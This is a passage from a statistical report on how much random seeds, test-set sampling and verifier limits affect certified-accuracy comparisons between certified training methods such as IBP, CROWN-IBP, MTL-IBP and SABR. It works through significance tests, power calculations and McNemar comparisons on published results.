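On CIFAR-10, the three architectures are about equally noisy. On MNIST, ResNeXt is more than four times as noisy as the convolutional network, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the gap comes from plain IBP (0.94 points) and CROWN-IBP (0.78). The improved version's noise is 0.17 points on the same architecture, so better training may have reduced the noise, but three runs per method are too few to be sure.

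The CTBENCH seed-noise figures all come from one architecture, so a paper that proposes a new architecture can't simply use them. They are more reliable for a paper that proposes a new loss for the architecture CTBENCH tested.

### The best-measured setting

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an ablation study by Shi and colleagues provides a much better noise estimate than their main results do. To find out which of their changes helped, they tested eight combinations of them under a short and a long training schedule, and trained each of the sixteen variants five times, for a total of 80 networks. The sixteen standard deviations range from 0.10 to 0.49 points. The pooled standard deviation is 0.32 points, with a 95% interval from 0.27 to 0.38 (own arithmetic).

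The seed standard deviation in CTBENCH for the same radius and nearly the same architecture is 0.35 points, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.58. The two groups worked four years apart and used different code and verifiers. Shi and colleagues certified with plain intervals only. That would make the comparison worthless for MTL-IBP, but it matters little for IBP. On an IBP-trained network at 2/255, Mao and colleagues certified 54.22% of the images with plain intervals and 55.99% with the full verifier. A seed standard deviation of about a third of a point is therefore a fairly safe figure for IBP training at 8/255 on a seven-layer network.

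Many papers include ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time. Ablations are meant to explain a gain, but repeating each variant even a few times with different seeds also shows how large a gain has to be to exceed seed noise.

Estimating seed noise from a single table entry is riskier. In another ablation on the same network and schedule, Shi and colleagues report a verified error of 68.07 ± 0.02%, while the three neighbouring entries have standard deviations of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.46. By my calculation, if the true standard deviation is 0.32, three runs would give 0.02 or less only about once in 250 tries, and five runs almost never would. Whatever the explanation, someone who took 0.02 as the noise would accept nearly any gain as real.

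### Runs that fail altogether

A seed standard deviation measures the spread among successful runs. Certified training can also fail outright, and a bell curve fitted to the successful runs can't be used to predict those failures.

Zhang and colleagues found that IBP training results could vary a lot across models and initial weights. They attributed this to the start of training, when the interval bounds are so loose that the loss gives little information about which weights would be better. Among eight medium-sized CIFAR-10 networks trained with one version of IBP at 8/255, the best had a verified error of 74.84%, the median 75.59% and the worst 97.93%, so the worst certified only about 2% of the images, compared with about 24% for the median. These networks differ in architecture, so the spread between them is not a measure of seed noise.

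Shi and colleagues traced the loose bounds to the usual ways of choosing initial weights. In a layer where each neuron has n inputs, the average width of the intervals grows by a factor of

(n / 2) × (average absolute weight).

With a common default initialisation, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Several such layers make the bounds useless. They chose smaller initial weights so that the factor is exactly 1, normalised the output of every layer, and added a temporary penalty on wide bounds.

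These changes raised certified accuracy at 8/255 but didn't reduce the convolutional network's ordinary seed noise. Without the changes, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.18 points on the short schedule and 0.28 on the long one. With all of them, it was 0.24 and 0.32. The changes may still have made failures rarer, since they were meant to keep training on short schedules from diverging or getting stuck.

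Mao and colleagues use the same initialisation, normalisation and penalty for all six certified methods, so their noise figures describe certified training after several years of work on its stability. For older code, or a new method that omits one of these components, a reader also needs to know how many runs the authors discarded, as well as how much the remaining runs varied.

### When nobody has repeated the method

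If no published repeats match, the remaining option is to train more networks. The cost varies enormously with the setting. Using the times that Mao and colleagues give for training and certification, ten runs would occupy one graphics card for the following periods (own arithmetic):

| Setting | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 13 hours | 38 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 3.5 days | 9 days |
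| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16 days | 35 days |

Researchers have little excuse for not reporting seed noise on MNIST at 0.1. A small research group can also measure it at 8/255, but may not be able to run each method ten times at 2/255.

One way to save time is to repeat only the method that trains faster and use its noise as an estimate for the other. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* did this in 2021 with ten IBP seeds. The CTBENCH results support this shortcut, since the six methods show no detectable difference in noise within a setting, but the support is weak for the reason given above and doesn't extend to a change of architecture. A sensible compromise is to repeat the baseline ten times and the new method three to five times, then check that the new method's results don't vary much more than the baseline's.

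None of the figures so far comes from a Lipschitz-bounded network or from randomized smoothing, and there is no good reason to assume they apply to either. A Lipschitz-bounded network has no intervals that can become loose during training. Its results could therefore vary less between seeds, but testing this requires repeated runs.

Smoothing has a further source of variation, because the certificate depends on a random sample of noisy copies. Certifying the same network twice can give two slightly different scores. Repeated training runs therefore mix the two sources, and one can separate them by certifying one network several times:

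(training spread)² = (total spread)² − (voting spread)².

If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across training runs and 0.3 points across repeated certifications of one network (invented numbers), training accounts for √(0.25 − 0.09), or 0.4 points. A gain between two smoothing methods should be compared with the total of 0.5, because each published score includes noise from both training and certification.

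### Why ordinary training may be so much noisier

Even the smallest of Le and Cao's standard deviations is more than ten times the largest pooled figure from CTBENCH (own arithmetic). Part of the reason may be that they measured certified robustness at radii where it falls steeply, and a rough formula gives the size of this effect. For every image there is a largest radius at which a verifier can still certify the network's answer. A network's certified share at radius ε is the share of images whose largest radius is at least ε. If another seed changes all these radii by the same small percentage, the score changes by roughly

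ε × (points lost per unit of radius) × (relative change in the radii).

On MNIST, the certified share of Le and Cao's networks falls by about 30 points for every 0.001 of radius, a slope of 30,000 points per unit. Multiplying that slope by ε = 0.007 gives 210 points, so a 14% change in the typical certified radius moves the score by about 29 points, which matches the largest standard deviation they found (own arithmetic). A 14% difference between two networks not trained for certification is not surprising.

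With certified training, certified accuracy falls much more slowly as the radius grows. Zhang and colleagues tested one large CROWN-IBP network on MNIST at three radii, and it certified 95.69% of the images at 0.2, 92.97% at 0.3 and 87.94% at 0.4. Around 0.3 it loses about 39 points per unit of radius, and multiplying that slope by the radius gives only about 12 points. The same 14% change in the certified radii would therefore change its certified accuracy by 1.6 points.

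That is still much more than the noise anyone has measured there. The pooled CTBENCH figure at MNIST 0.3 is 0.12 points, which would correspond to a change of only about 1% in the certified radii. Steepness thus accounts for a factor of about 18 in the full gap of about 240 between ordinary and certified training. The remaining factor of 13 must come from something else, and the simplest explanation is that certified radii really are steadier across seeds (own arithmetic). The comparison is rough, because it takes the slope from one network and the noise from others with a different training radius, but it suggests that steepness is only part of the explanation.

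Two mechanisms could make the radii of ordinary networks vary more between seeds. The first is that differences in bound width compound from layer to layer. If one seed gives bounds that are 3.3% wider in each of four layers, the bounds at the output are 14% wider. Certified training pushes every run towards tight bounds, which ordinary training doesn't do. Le and Cao's verifier uses tighter bounds than plain intervals, so the effect on their networks may be weaker than in this example.

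The second involves unstable neurons, the ReLUs whose input can be positive or negative within the allowed region. A verifier that splits each of them into two cases may have to check 2ᵏ cases for k unstable neurons, so ten more can multiply the work by 1,024. Mao and colleagues found that unstable neurons were most common in ordinarily trained networks. In their CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255, at most 1.26% of the neurons were unstable after IBP training and at most 3.42% after MTL-IBP. With a limit of five minutes per image, a seed that produces slightly more unstable neurons could make verification time out on many images.

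The steep-curve explanation is a hypothesis that nobody seems to have tested directly. The most informative experiment would be to take ten ordinary networks that differ only in their seed and search for the largest certified radius of each image. If the explanation is right, the median radius should vary between networks with a standard deviation of roughly 14%, and the ten curves of certified share should nearly coincide once each network's radii are divided by its own median. If they don't, the seed changes which images are easy to certify, and its effect is not a simple shift.

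Repeating the test with certified training, at radii well beyond the one used in training, would show whether those networks vary little between seeds at any radius or only where their curve is flat. If their certified radii vary by just 1%, the seed standard deviation would be about 2 points even on a slope as steep as Le and Cao's. A spread of 20 points would mean that the low published figures hold only near the training radius and could not be used to judge a gain at a larger one.

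Two easier checks could separate the other possible causes of the spread. Training the ordinary networks for a fixed number of passes over the training data, instead of stopping at a set accuracy, would show how much of the spread comes from the stopping rule. Giving the verifier an hour per image instead of five minutes would show how much comes from the time limit.

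## Testing a gain against seed noise

A gain in certified accuracy is a difference between two scores, and the seed affects both. Testing a gain means working out how large a difference the seeds alone would often produce and checking whether the gain is larger.

### One run of each method

If two methods have the same seed standard deviation, σ, the difference between single runs has a standard error of √2 × σ, because both runs are noisy. For bell-shaped scores, a single-run gain is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds

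1.96 × √2 × σ ≈ 2.8σ.

The factor 1.96 is right only if σ is known exactly. The pooled figures from CTBENCH are estimates with 12 degrees of freedom, two for each of the six methods. The t-distribution, a wider version of the bell curve, allows for this uncertainty by replacing 1.96 with 2.18, which raises the threshold to about 3.1σ. In percentage points, the thresholds are as follows (own arithmetic).

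| Setting | Pooled σ | Threshold if σ were exact | Threshold with σ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.42 | 1.17 | 1.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small CIFAR-10 network with 500 seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.20 points in natural accuracy. He found that scores near 90.5% and 91.0% were equally common, so the seed alone could explain a half-point difference. For this standard deviation, the formula gives a threshold of 0.55 points.

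In Mao and colleagues' main comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network has a certified accuracy of 64.41% and the SABR network has 63.61%. The gap of 0.80 points is well below the threshold of 1.30 points.

People also compare the mean of several new runs with a single published number. The published number has the noise of one run, so for a mean of three runs the standard error of the difference is σ × √(1 + 1/3), or 1.15σ. Mao and colleagues report that most of their improvements over the literature are larger than 3σ, which is 2.6 of these standard errors. That is good evidence if σ was estimated from many runs. If it was estimated from only the three new runs, the t-distribution has two degrees of freedom, and the improvement has to exceed about 5 times the measured standard deviation (own arithmetic).

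### Several runs of each method

With n runs of each method, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

σ × √(2/n).

The methods may also have different spreads. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend Welch's t-test for this case. They wrote for reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, but the test works for any score that varies from run to run. For methods with means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ runs, it uses

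t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

which is the difference in units of its standard error. The degrees of freedom are

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)].

A smaller ν means a less certain standard error, and so a larger critical value for t.

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report three-seed results of 64.00 ± 0.37 for MTL-IBP and 63.62 ± 0.22 for SABR.

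1. The difference is 64.00 − 63.62 = 0.38 points.
2. The squared standard errors of the two means are 0.37²/3 = 0.0456 and 0.22²/3 = 0.0161. They add up to 0.0618, and the square root is 0.249.
3. t is 0.38/0.249, or about 1.53.
4. ν is 0.0618² / (0.0456²/2 + 0.0161²/2), or about 3.3.
5. With 3.3 degrees of freedom, the critical value for a 95% interval is about 3.05. Multiplying it by 0.249 gives 0.76.
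6. The interval is 0.38 ± 0.76, or roughly −0.4 to 1.1 points.

The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant. The p-value is about 0.22, so two equally good methods would differ by at least this much in more than one experiment in five. The single networks in the main comparison differed by 0.80 points, twice the difference between the means.

IBP scored 55.32 ± 0.68 in the same setting. MTL-IBP is ahead by 8.68 points, with a standard error of 0.45 and a t of about 19. The 95% interval is 7.3 to 10.1 points. Three seeds are more than enough to detect a gain of this size, even though IBP has the largest measured noise of the six methods.

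The test can also use the pooled standard deviation of 0.42 instead of the two three-run standard deviations, which sometimes changes the conclusion. For MTL-IBP and SABR it makes almost no difference. The standard error rises to 0.34, but the critical value falls to 2.18 because the noise estimate now uses 18 runs, so the interval is again about −0.4 to 1.1.

CROWN-IBP, however, beats plain IBP by 1.37 points at this radius. Welch's test gives an interval from −0.1 to 2.8, just short of significance. With the pooled standard deviation, the interval is 0.6 to 2.1 and the p-value is about 0.002 (own arithmetic). The pooled test is more powerful, but it assumes all six methods are equally noisy, and these two had the largest standard deviations. The gain is probably real, and two or three more runs of each method would settle the question without that assumption.

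### Why "not significant" does not mean "no gain"

The interval for MTL-IBP against SABR includes both zero and a gain of one point, so the three seeds are compatible with either. Papers on certified training would report a gain of that size. Colas and colleagues note that when a difference fails the test, evidence for it is lacking, but more runs may still reveal it.

Colas and colleagues compare two variants of a learning algorithm that controls a simulated running robot. With five seeds each, the variants scored 3,523 and 4,905 on average, and the p-value was 0.1. A test with five seeds each would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. With ten seeds each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was clearly significant. They report a p-value of 0.0037, although applying the formula above to their rounded figures gives about 0.01.

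A test can also produce a false positive. In another of their examples, two groups of five runs used the same algorithm with the same settings, yet differed with a p-value of 0.031.

If MTL-IBP's true advantage over SABR were 0.38 points and σ were 0.42, Welch's test with three seeds per method would detect it in only about one experiment in nine. Using the pooled noise figure would raise this to about one in six. Even if σ were known exactly, a difference would need to reach 0.67 points to be significant, so every significant result in favour of MTL-IBP would overstate the true gain by at least three quarters (own arithmetic).

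Claiming that two methods are equally good requires showing that any difference between them is too small to matter. If 0.2 points is too small to matter, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. At 2/255 this takes more than 34 runs of each method, because with 34 the interval extends 0.2 points either side of the measured difference and would fit only if that difference were exactly zero (own arithmetic).

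### How many runs a gain needs

It is best to choose the number of runs before training. The usual aim is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the true gain is δ. A test at the 5% level needs a difference of 1.96 standard errors. To exceed that 80% of the time, the true gain has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, so

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n).

Solving for n gives

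n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

runs of each method. The unrounded factor is 15.7. A gain as large as σ needs 16 runs of each method, and a gain half as large needs about 63. When only the planned runs provide the estimate of σ, one or two extra runs make up for the uncertainty.

In Mao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, one run of MTL-IBP, including certification, took about 22 hours at 8/255 and about 85 hours at 2/255. SABR took about 29 hours at 8/255 and about 51 hours at 2/255. The two settings used different graphics cards. The table gives this report's calculation of the time one card would need to compare the two methods with 80% power.

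| True gain (points) | Runs of each, 2/255 | Time, 2/255 | Runs of each, 8/255 | Time, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 68 days | 8 | 17 days |
| 0.25 | 45 | 255 days | 32 | 68 days |
| 0.1 | 279 | 4.3 years | 197 | 14 months |

A group with eight GPUs can test a gain of half a percentage point at radius 2/255 in nine days. Almost no group has enough compute to test a gain of a tenth of a point at that radius, and three seeds are too few to establish one.

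Faster training wouldn't help much at 2/255, since certification takes 88% of the time for MTL-IBP. Certifying only some of the test images would be quicker, but it adds test-set error. Reusing baseline runs is a better way to save time. If someone has already trained the baseline many times with the same code and verifier, its mean is nearly free of seed noise. The new method then needs only about 8σ²/δ² runs, half as many as it would otherwise, and the baseline needs no new ones.

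The plan is reliable only if the estimate of σ is accurate. To detect a gain of half a point at 2/255, the formula gives one run with the standard deviation measured for TAPS (0.09) and 30 runs with the one for IBP (0.68). The pooled figure gives 12 (own arithmetic). Colas and colleagues show that even five pilot runs can produce a misleading estimate. In their simulated example, the correct number was 17 runs, but an underestimate of σ that could easily occur by chance reduced it to 7. They advise doing at least 20 pilot runs, which few people in certified training can manage, and then using more runs than the formula gives.

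### Sharing seeds between methods

Researchers often train the new method and the baseline with the same list of seeds and then analyse the difference for each seed. This helps if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the exact condition. If ρ is the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds, and both have standard deviation σ, the variance of the average difference is

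2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

A correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to a tenth, a correlation of zero changes nothing, and a negative correlation makes the comparison noisier.

Sharma tested this on an economic simulation in which a government learns a tax policy for 100 households, with or without a universal basic income. Across 22 shared seeds, the correlations between the two versions ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the basic income changed a measure of wealth inequality by −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027 when he paired runs by seed, and −0.097 to 0.018 when he treated them as independent. His explanation is that learning settles into one of a few tax regimes, and that the seed largely determines which one, with or without the basic income.

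There is less reason to expect the scores of two certified training methods to be correlated when they share a seed. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that changing the last binary digit of a single initial weight made results after training vary about as much as changing any other source of randomness. Two methods with different losses produce weights that differ by far more than this after the first update, so an advantage one method gets from a starting point may not carry over to the other. The correlation could still be above zero, but measuring it requires the score for each seed, not just a mean and standard deviation.

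Pairing runs by seed can widen the interval when there are few runs, because a paired test has fewer degrees of freedom. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, since at worst it doesn't help, but that is true only of the variance. With three seeds, a paired test has two degrees of freedom and a critical value of 4.30, compared with four and 2.78 for an unpaired test that assumes equal spreads. Pairing therefore gives a narrower interval only if the correlation between paired runs is above roughly 0.58. With ten seeds, about 0.14 is enough (own arithmetic). It is sensible to share the seeds, which takes no extra compute, and to decide before training whether to use a paired test. With three to five seeds and no evidence of a high correlation, the unpaired test is the better choice.

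(The same appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues adds the two standard deviations to get the noise of an unpaired difference. For independent runs it is the variances that add, as in their main text, and the shortcut overstates the noise by up to 41%.)

Comparing methods on the same data split is more clearly worthwhile. In *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict Californian house prices. The error had a range of 0.0185 across 50 training seeds and 0.0621 across 50 random splits into training and test data. Papers on certified training usually use each dataset's standard split, so their methods already share this source of noise.

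### Bootstrap and permutation tests with few runs

The t-test assumes roughly bell-shaped scores. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by treating the observed runs as a stand-in for all possible runs. It draws n scores at random from each method's n runs, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the means. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval.

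Three runs are too few to represent all possible runs in a bootstrap. One in nine bootstrap samples consists of the same run three times, and no sample can contain a score outside the observed range. For MTL-IBP and SABR, a bootstrap interval would extend only about 0.4 points on either side of the difference, compared with 0.76 for Welch's test (own arithmetic, approximate). The gain would come close to significance only because the bootstrap underestimates the noise.

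Colas and colleagues measured false positive rates by repeatedly splitting 42 runs of a single algorithm into two groups and comparing them as if they came from different methods. With small samples, the bootstrap produced false positives about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Welch's test came closer to 5%, though sometimes slightly above it. They recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

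With too few seeds, a permutation test can't detect even a large gain. For paired seeds, the test measures how often randomly swapping the two methods' labels within each pair would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. Three pairs allow only eight combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/8, or 0.25. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six pairs, even if the new method wins by ten points on every seed (own arithmetic).

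*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends using paired seeds, bootstrap intervals and permutation tests together. It warns that with three seeds, a gain of one to two points will usually not count as significant. That is sensible for the small image and text classifiers it studied, but the one-to-two-point range doesn't transfer to certified training. At CIFAR-10 2/255, a gain of 1.5 points between three-run means is more than four standard errors using the pooled noise figure (own arithmetic). An outside estimate of σ makes up for much of the information that three seeds can't provide.

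### How often the new method would win

With enough runs, even a tiny gain becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore propose estimating P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A beats a run of method B, as the share of paired runs that A wins. They accept A as better if the confidence interval for this probability has a lower end above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and an upper end above a threshold for a meaningful gain, which they suggest setting at 0.75.

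If the scores follow bell curves with the same σ, a true gain of δ corresponds to

P(A > B) = Φ(δ / (√2 × σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gain of about 0.95σ. For MTL-IBP against SABR at 2/255, a gain of 0.38 points and a σ of 0.42 give 0.74. Someone who trained each method once would then see MTL-IBP win about three times out of four, if the measured gain is the true one (own arithmetic).

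A gain equal to the seed standard deviation, σ, corresponds to a probability of 0.76, almost exactly the threshold of Bouthillier and colleagues. Le and Cao's comparison of a gain with σ is therefore a reasonable way to judge whether someone who trains only once is likely to benefit. It still can't establish whether the average gain is real, because σ doesn't shrink as the number of runs grows.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested the effect of such a fixed threshold in simulations based on their five tasks, comparing rules for declaring one method better than another. Comparing single runs with a threshold of about 2σ gave false alarms about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful gains. Averaging 50 runs with the same threshold reduced false alarms to below 5% but missed about 90% of meaningful gains. Their own criterion gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30%.

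The criterion needs many runs, however. For a threshold of 0.75, Bouthillier and colleagues calculate that each method needs 29 runs to have at most a 5% chance of missing a gain of that size. Running both MTL-IBP and SABR 29 times at 2/255 would take one graphics card about 164 days. With only three runs of each method, the criterion fails. If A wins all three pairs, every bootstrap sample also consists of three wins, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. This looks like certainty, but two equally good methods would produce three wins for A one time in eight (own arithmetic).

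A small gain can also have a high probability of winning. On MNIST at 0.1, where σ is 0.06, a gain of five or six images in 10,000 is enough to win three times out of four (own arithmetic). It makes sense to report the probability with the gain in points and its confidence interval.

### Small gains in several settings

A gain that is too small to be significant in any one setting can be convincing if it recurs in many. One simple method converts each p-value into a z-score, the number of standard errors with that p-value on an ordinary bell curve, with a minus sign if the new method did worse. For k settings, the combined score is

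Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k.

If a method gained 1.2 standard errors in each of five settings (invented numbers), each p-value would be about 0.23. The combined score would be 6/√5, or about 2.7, with a p-value of 0.007. The scores can be combined this way because each setting has its own networks and therefore independent seed noise.

The comparison between MTL-IBP and SABR shows what can go wrong. The table uses the three-seed means and the pooled noise figures (own arithmetic).

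| Setting | MTL-IBP minus SABR (points) | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | −0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | +0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +0.26 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +6.35 | 0.21 | below 10⁻⁹ |

The three small positive differences have a combined p-value of about 0.04, but choosing them because they are positive biases the result. Including MNIST at 0.1 raises the p-value to 0.45. Adding TinyImageNet as well makes the combined result highly significant, but only because the advantage in that setting is significant on its own. A combined test is fair only if it includes every setting, or a selection made before anyone saw the results. Even then, it can't show that the gain is present in every setting.

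Counting wins is a cruder option. Five wins in five settings give a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, so a count needs at least six settings to reach the 5% level. Bouthillier and colleagues object similarly to tests that treat each dataset as one observation, because most papers use only three to five datasets.

Testing many settings separately makes false alarms more likely, because each test at the 5% level has its own chance of one. The six methods in CTBENCH form 15 pairs, which makes 75 comparisons across five settings. If all the methods were equally good, about four of these would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, as for the six Mars Frost radii. Correcting the comparison of MTL-IBP and SABR for the five settings raises the p-value for SABR's lead on MNIST at 0.1 from 0.04 to 0.18, and only the TinyImageNet result remains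 significant. CROWN-IBP's lead over IBP at CIFAR-10 2/255 remains significant after correction for the 15 pairs in that setting, with a p-value of about 0.03, provided that the pooled noise figure is right for both methods (own arithmetic).

Whether a paper needs to correct for multiple comparisons depends on its claim. If it tests five settings and reports a gain in whichever ones come out significant, it has to correct for all five tests. No correction is needed if it claims a gain in every setting, because that claim is supported only if every test is significant on its own.

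## Errors from the test set and the verifier

More training runs reduce the seed noise in a comparison, but they don't remove errors from the test set or the verifier, because all runs use the same test images and verifier. The test set may happen to favor one method, or the verifier may time out more often on one method's networks.

### The size of the test set

Certified accuracy on a test set estimates the share of all similar images that the network would classify correctly and the verifier could certify. If that share is p and the test set is a random sample of m images, the estimate has a standard error of

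√(p(1 − p)/m).

This binomial standard error also describes the share of heads in m tosses of a coin. It is largest when p is 50% (own arithmetic, in percentage points):

| Test images | Standard error at 50% | Standard error at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A score of 50% on 100 images, the number that Le and Cao used, has a 95% confidence interval from about 40 to 60%.

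Test-set error applies in full when a paper claims that its method would certify a larger share of new photographs like those in the test set. If the paper claims only that the method certifies more of the 10,000 standard CIFAR-10 test images, there is no test-set error, because the claim covers only those images.

In some fields, test-set error is smaller than seed noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and put the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points. They repeated one training run with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4%, a range of 7.7 points. In certified training, the two errors are closer in size. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a single score of about 64% has a test-set standard error of 0.48 points, and the pooled seed standard deviation is 0.42. On MNIST at 0.3, the test-set error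 is about twice the seed noise, 0.24 against 0.12 (own arithmetic).

### Comparing two networks on the same images

The binomial formula overstates the sampling error in a gain, because papers usually test the new method and its baseline on the same images. An unusually hard test set lowers both scores. Images that both networks certify, or that neither does, cancel out of the difference, so the gain depends only on images that exactly one network certifies.

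Let b be the number of images that only the new network certifies, and c the number that only the baseline certifies. The gain is (b − c)/m, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m.

McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If neither network is better, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, and the quantity (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

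Mao and colleagues count the uncertified test images for two IBP networks on MNIST at 0.3, one with five layers and one with the usual seven. The five-layer network has no certificate on 771 of the 10,000 images, and the seven-layer network has none on 620. Both networks lack a certificate on 526 of the same images.

1. Only the seven-layer network certifies 771 − 526 = 245 images.
2. Only the five-layer network certifies 620 − 526 = 94 images.
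3. The gain is 245 − 94 = 151 images, or 1.51 points.
4. McNemar's quantity is 151²/339, or about 67, far above 3.84.
5. The standard error is 0.18 points, so the 95% interval is about 1.2 to 1.9 points (own arithmetic).

The standard error would have been 0.36 points if each network had been tested on a separate test set. Using the same images halves it because the networks fail on so many of the same ones. If their failures were independent, they would have only about 48 failed images in common.

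Seven-layer networks from different training methods agree even more closely than these two. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues' six networks, each trained with a different certified training method, all certify the same 9,180 images, and none certifies another 452. They split on the other 368, so no pair can disagree on more images than that. An image that k of the six networks certify adds k(6 − k) disagreements across the 15 pairs. Summing these over all images and dividing by 15 gives an average disagreement of about 163 images per pair. The table shows the same calculation for the other settings with published counts (own arithmetic, standard errors in points).

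| Setting | Images that split the six networks | Average disagreement per pair | Standard error of a gain, same images | Standard error of a gain, separate test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 164 | 73 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 368 | 163 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3,339 | 1,509 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2,526 | 1,120 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

For a typical pair on MNIST at 0.3, a lead of 25 images, or 0.25 points, is enough for significance. MTL-IBP leads IBP by ten images in that setting.

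McNemar's test requires the verdict on each image, but papers usually publish only totals. Anyone with the trained networks can recover the verdicts by rerunning the verifier, and Mao and colleagues have released their networks. Where rerunning is impractical, the average disagreements above are a reasonable substitute when the methods compared are from the same family. A significant result still applies only to the two networks tested, not to the methods that trained them, as Reimers and Gurevych's experiment with identical "methods" showed.

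### Real differences between seeds and luck with the images

Two networks that differ only in their seed can score differently because one really is better, or because the test set happens to contain more of the images that it classifies correctly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argued that the second reason explains nearly all of the difference in ordinary accuracy.

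He trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, 60,000 of them for each of several training lengths, and split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. After short training, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. After 64 passes through the training data, this link had almost vanished. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

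His explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. About 36.2% of the networks classified one particular test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two events were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Each network's score is then like the result of 10,000 separate coin tosses, each with its own bias. If a share pᵢ of the networks get image i right, luck alone gives the scores a variance of

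(1/m²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Subtracting this from the measured variance leaves the variance due to real differences between networks, apart from a negligible correction factor. For the long training runs, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan estimates that the real standard deviation, measured on an unlimited supply of new images, would be 0.033 points.

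He also found exceptions. Fine-tuning BERT-large, a language model whose training is unstable, gave a standard deviation of 2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 after the correction. Real differences were also larger when the test images came from a different source than the training images. For networks trained on ImageNet photographs, the real standard deviation was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches.

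Certified accuracy may behave differently from ordinary accuracy, which we can check roughly with the CTBENCH counts. Two runs of the same method disagree on image i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the variance due to luck is half the expected number of disagreements, divided by m². CTBENCH does not report disagreements between seeds, but networks from different methods should disagree at least as often as networks from the same one. The average disagreement in the table therefore gives an upper bound on this variance.

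For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, test-set luck can produce a standard deviation of at most √(1,509/2)/10,000, or 0.27 points, compared with a seed standard deviation of 0.42. Luck therefore explains at most about 43% of the variance, and the real differences between networks have a standard deviation of at least 0.32 points. The result at 8/255 is similar. On MNIST at 0.1, luck could explain all of the variance (own arithmetic). None of this is conclusive, because the noise figures come from only three runs. If the seed noise at 2/255 is at the low end of its interval, 0.30 points, it could be mostly luck. The best estimate is still that certified training on CIFAR-10 produces networks of measurably different quality, unlike the ordinary training Jordan studied.

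By the same reasoning, the two kinds of error can be combined without counting the luck twice. For a gain between single runs, the total variance is the squared McNemar standard error plus twice the variance of the real seed differences. Using the full seed variance instead is safe but slightly too strict. At 2/255, it gives a standard error of at most √(0.39² + 2 × 0.42²), or 0.71 points. The threshold for a claim about new images is therefore at most 1.4 points, compared with 1.2 for a claim about the standard test set. On MNIST at 0.1, the threshold rises from 0.16 to at most 0.23 points (own arithmetic, treating the noise figures as exact).

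With several runs of each method, the test-set error is easy to estimate directly. Each image's difference is the share of the new method's runs that certify it minus the share of the baseline's runs that do. The standard deviation of these differences across images, divided by √m, where m is the number of test images, is the test-set standard error of the average gain.

### Two halves of fifty images

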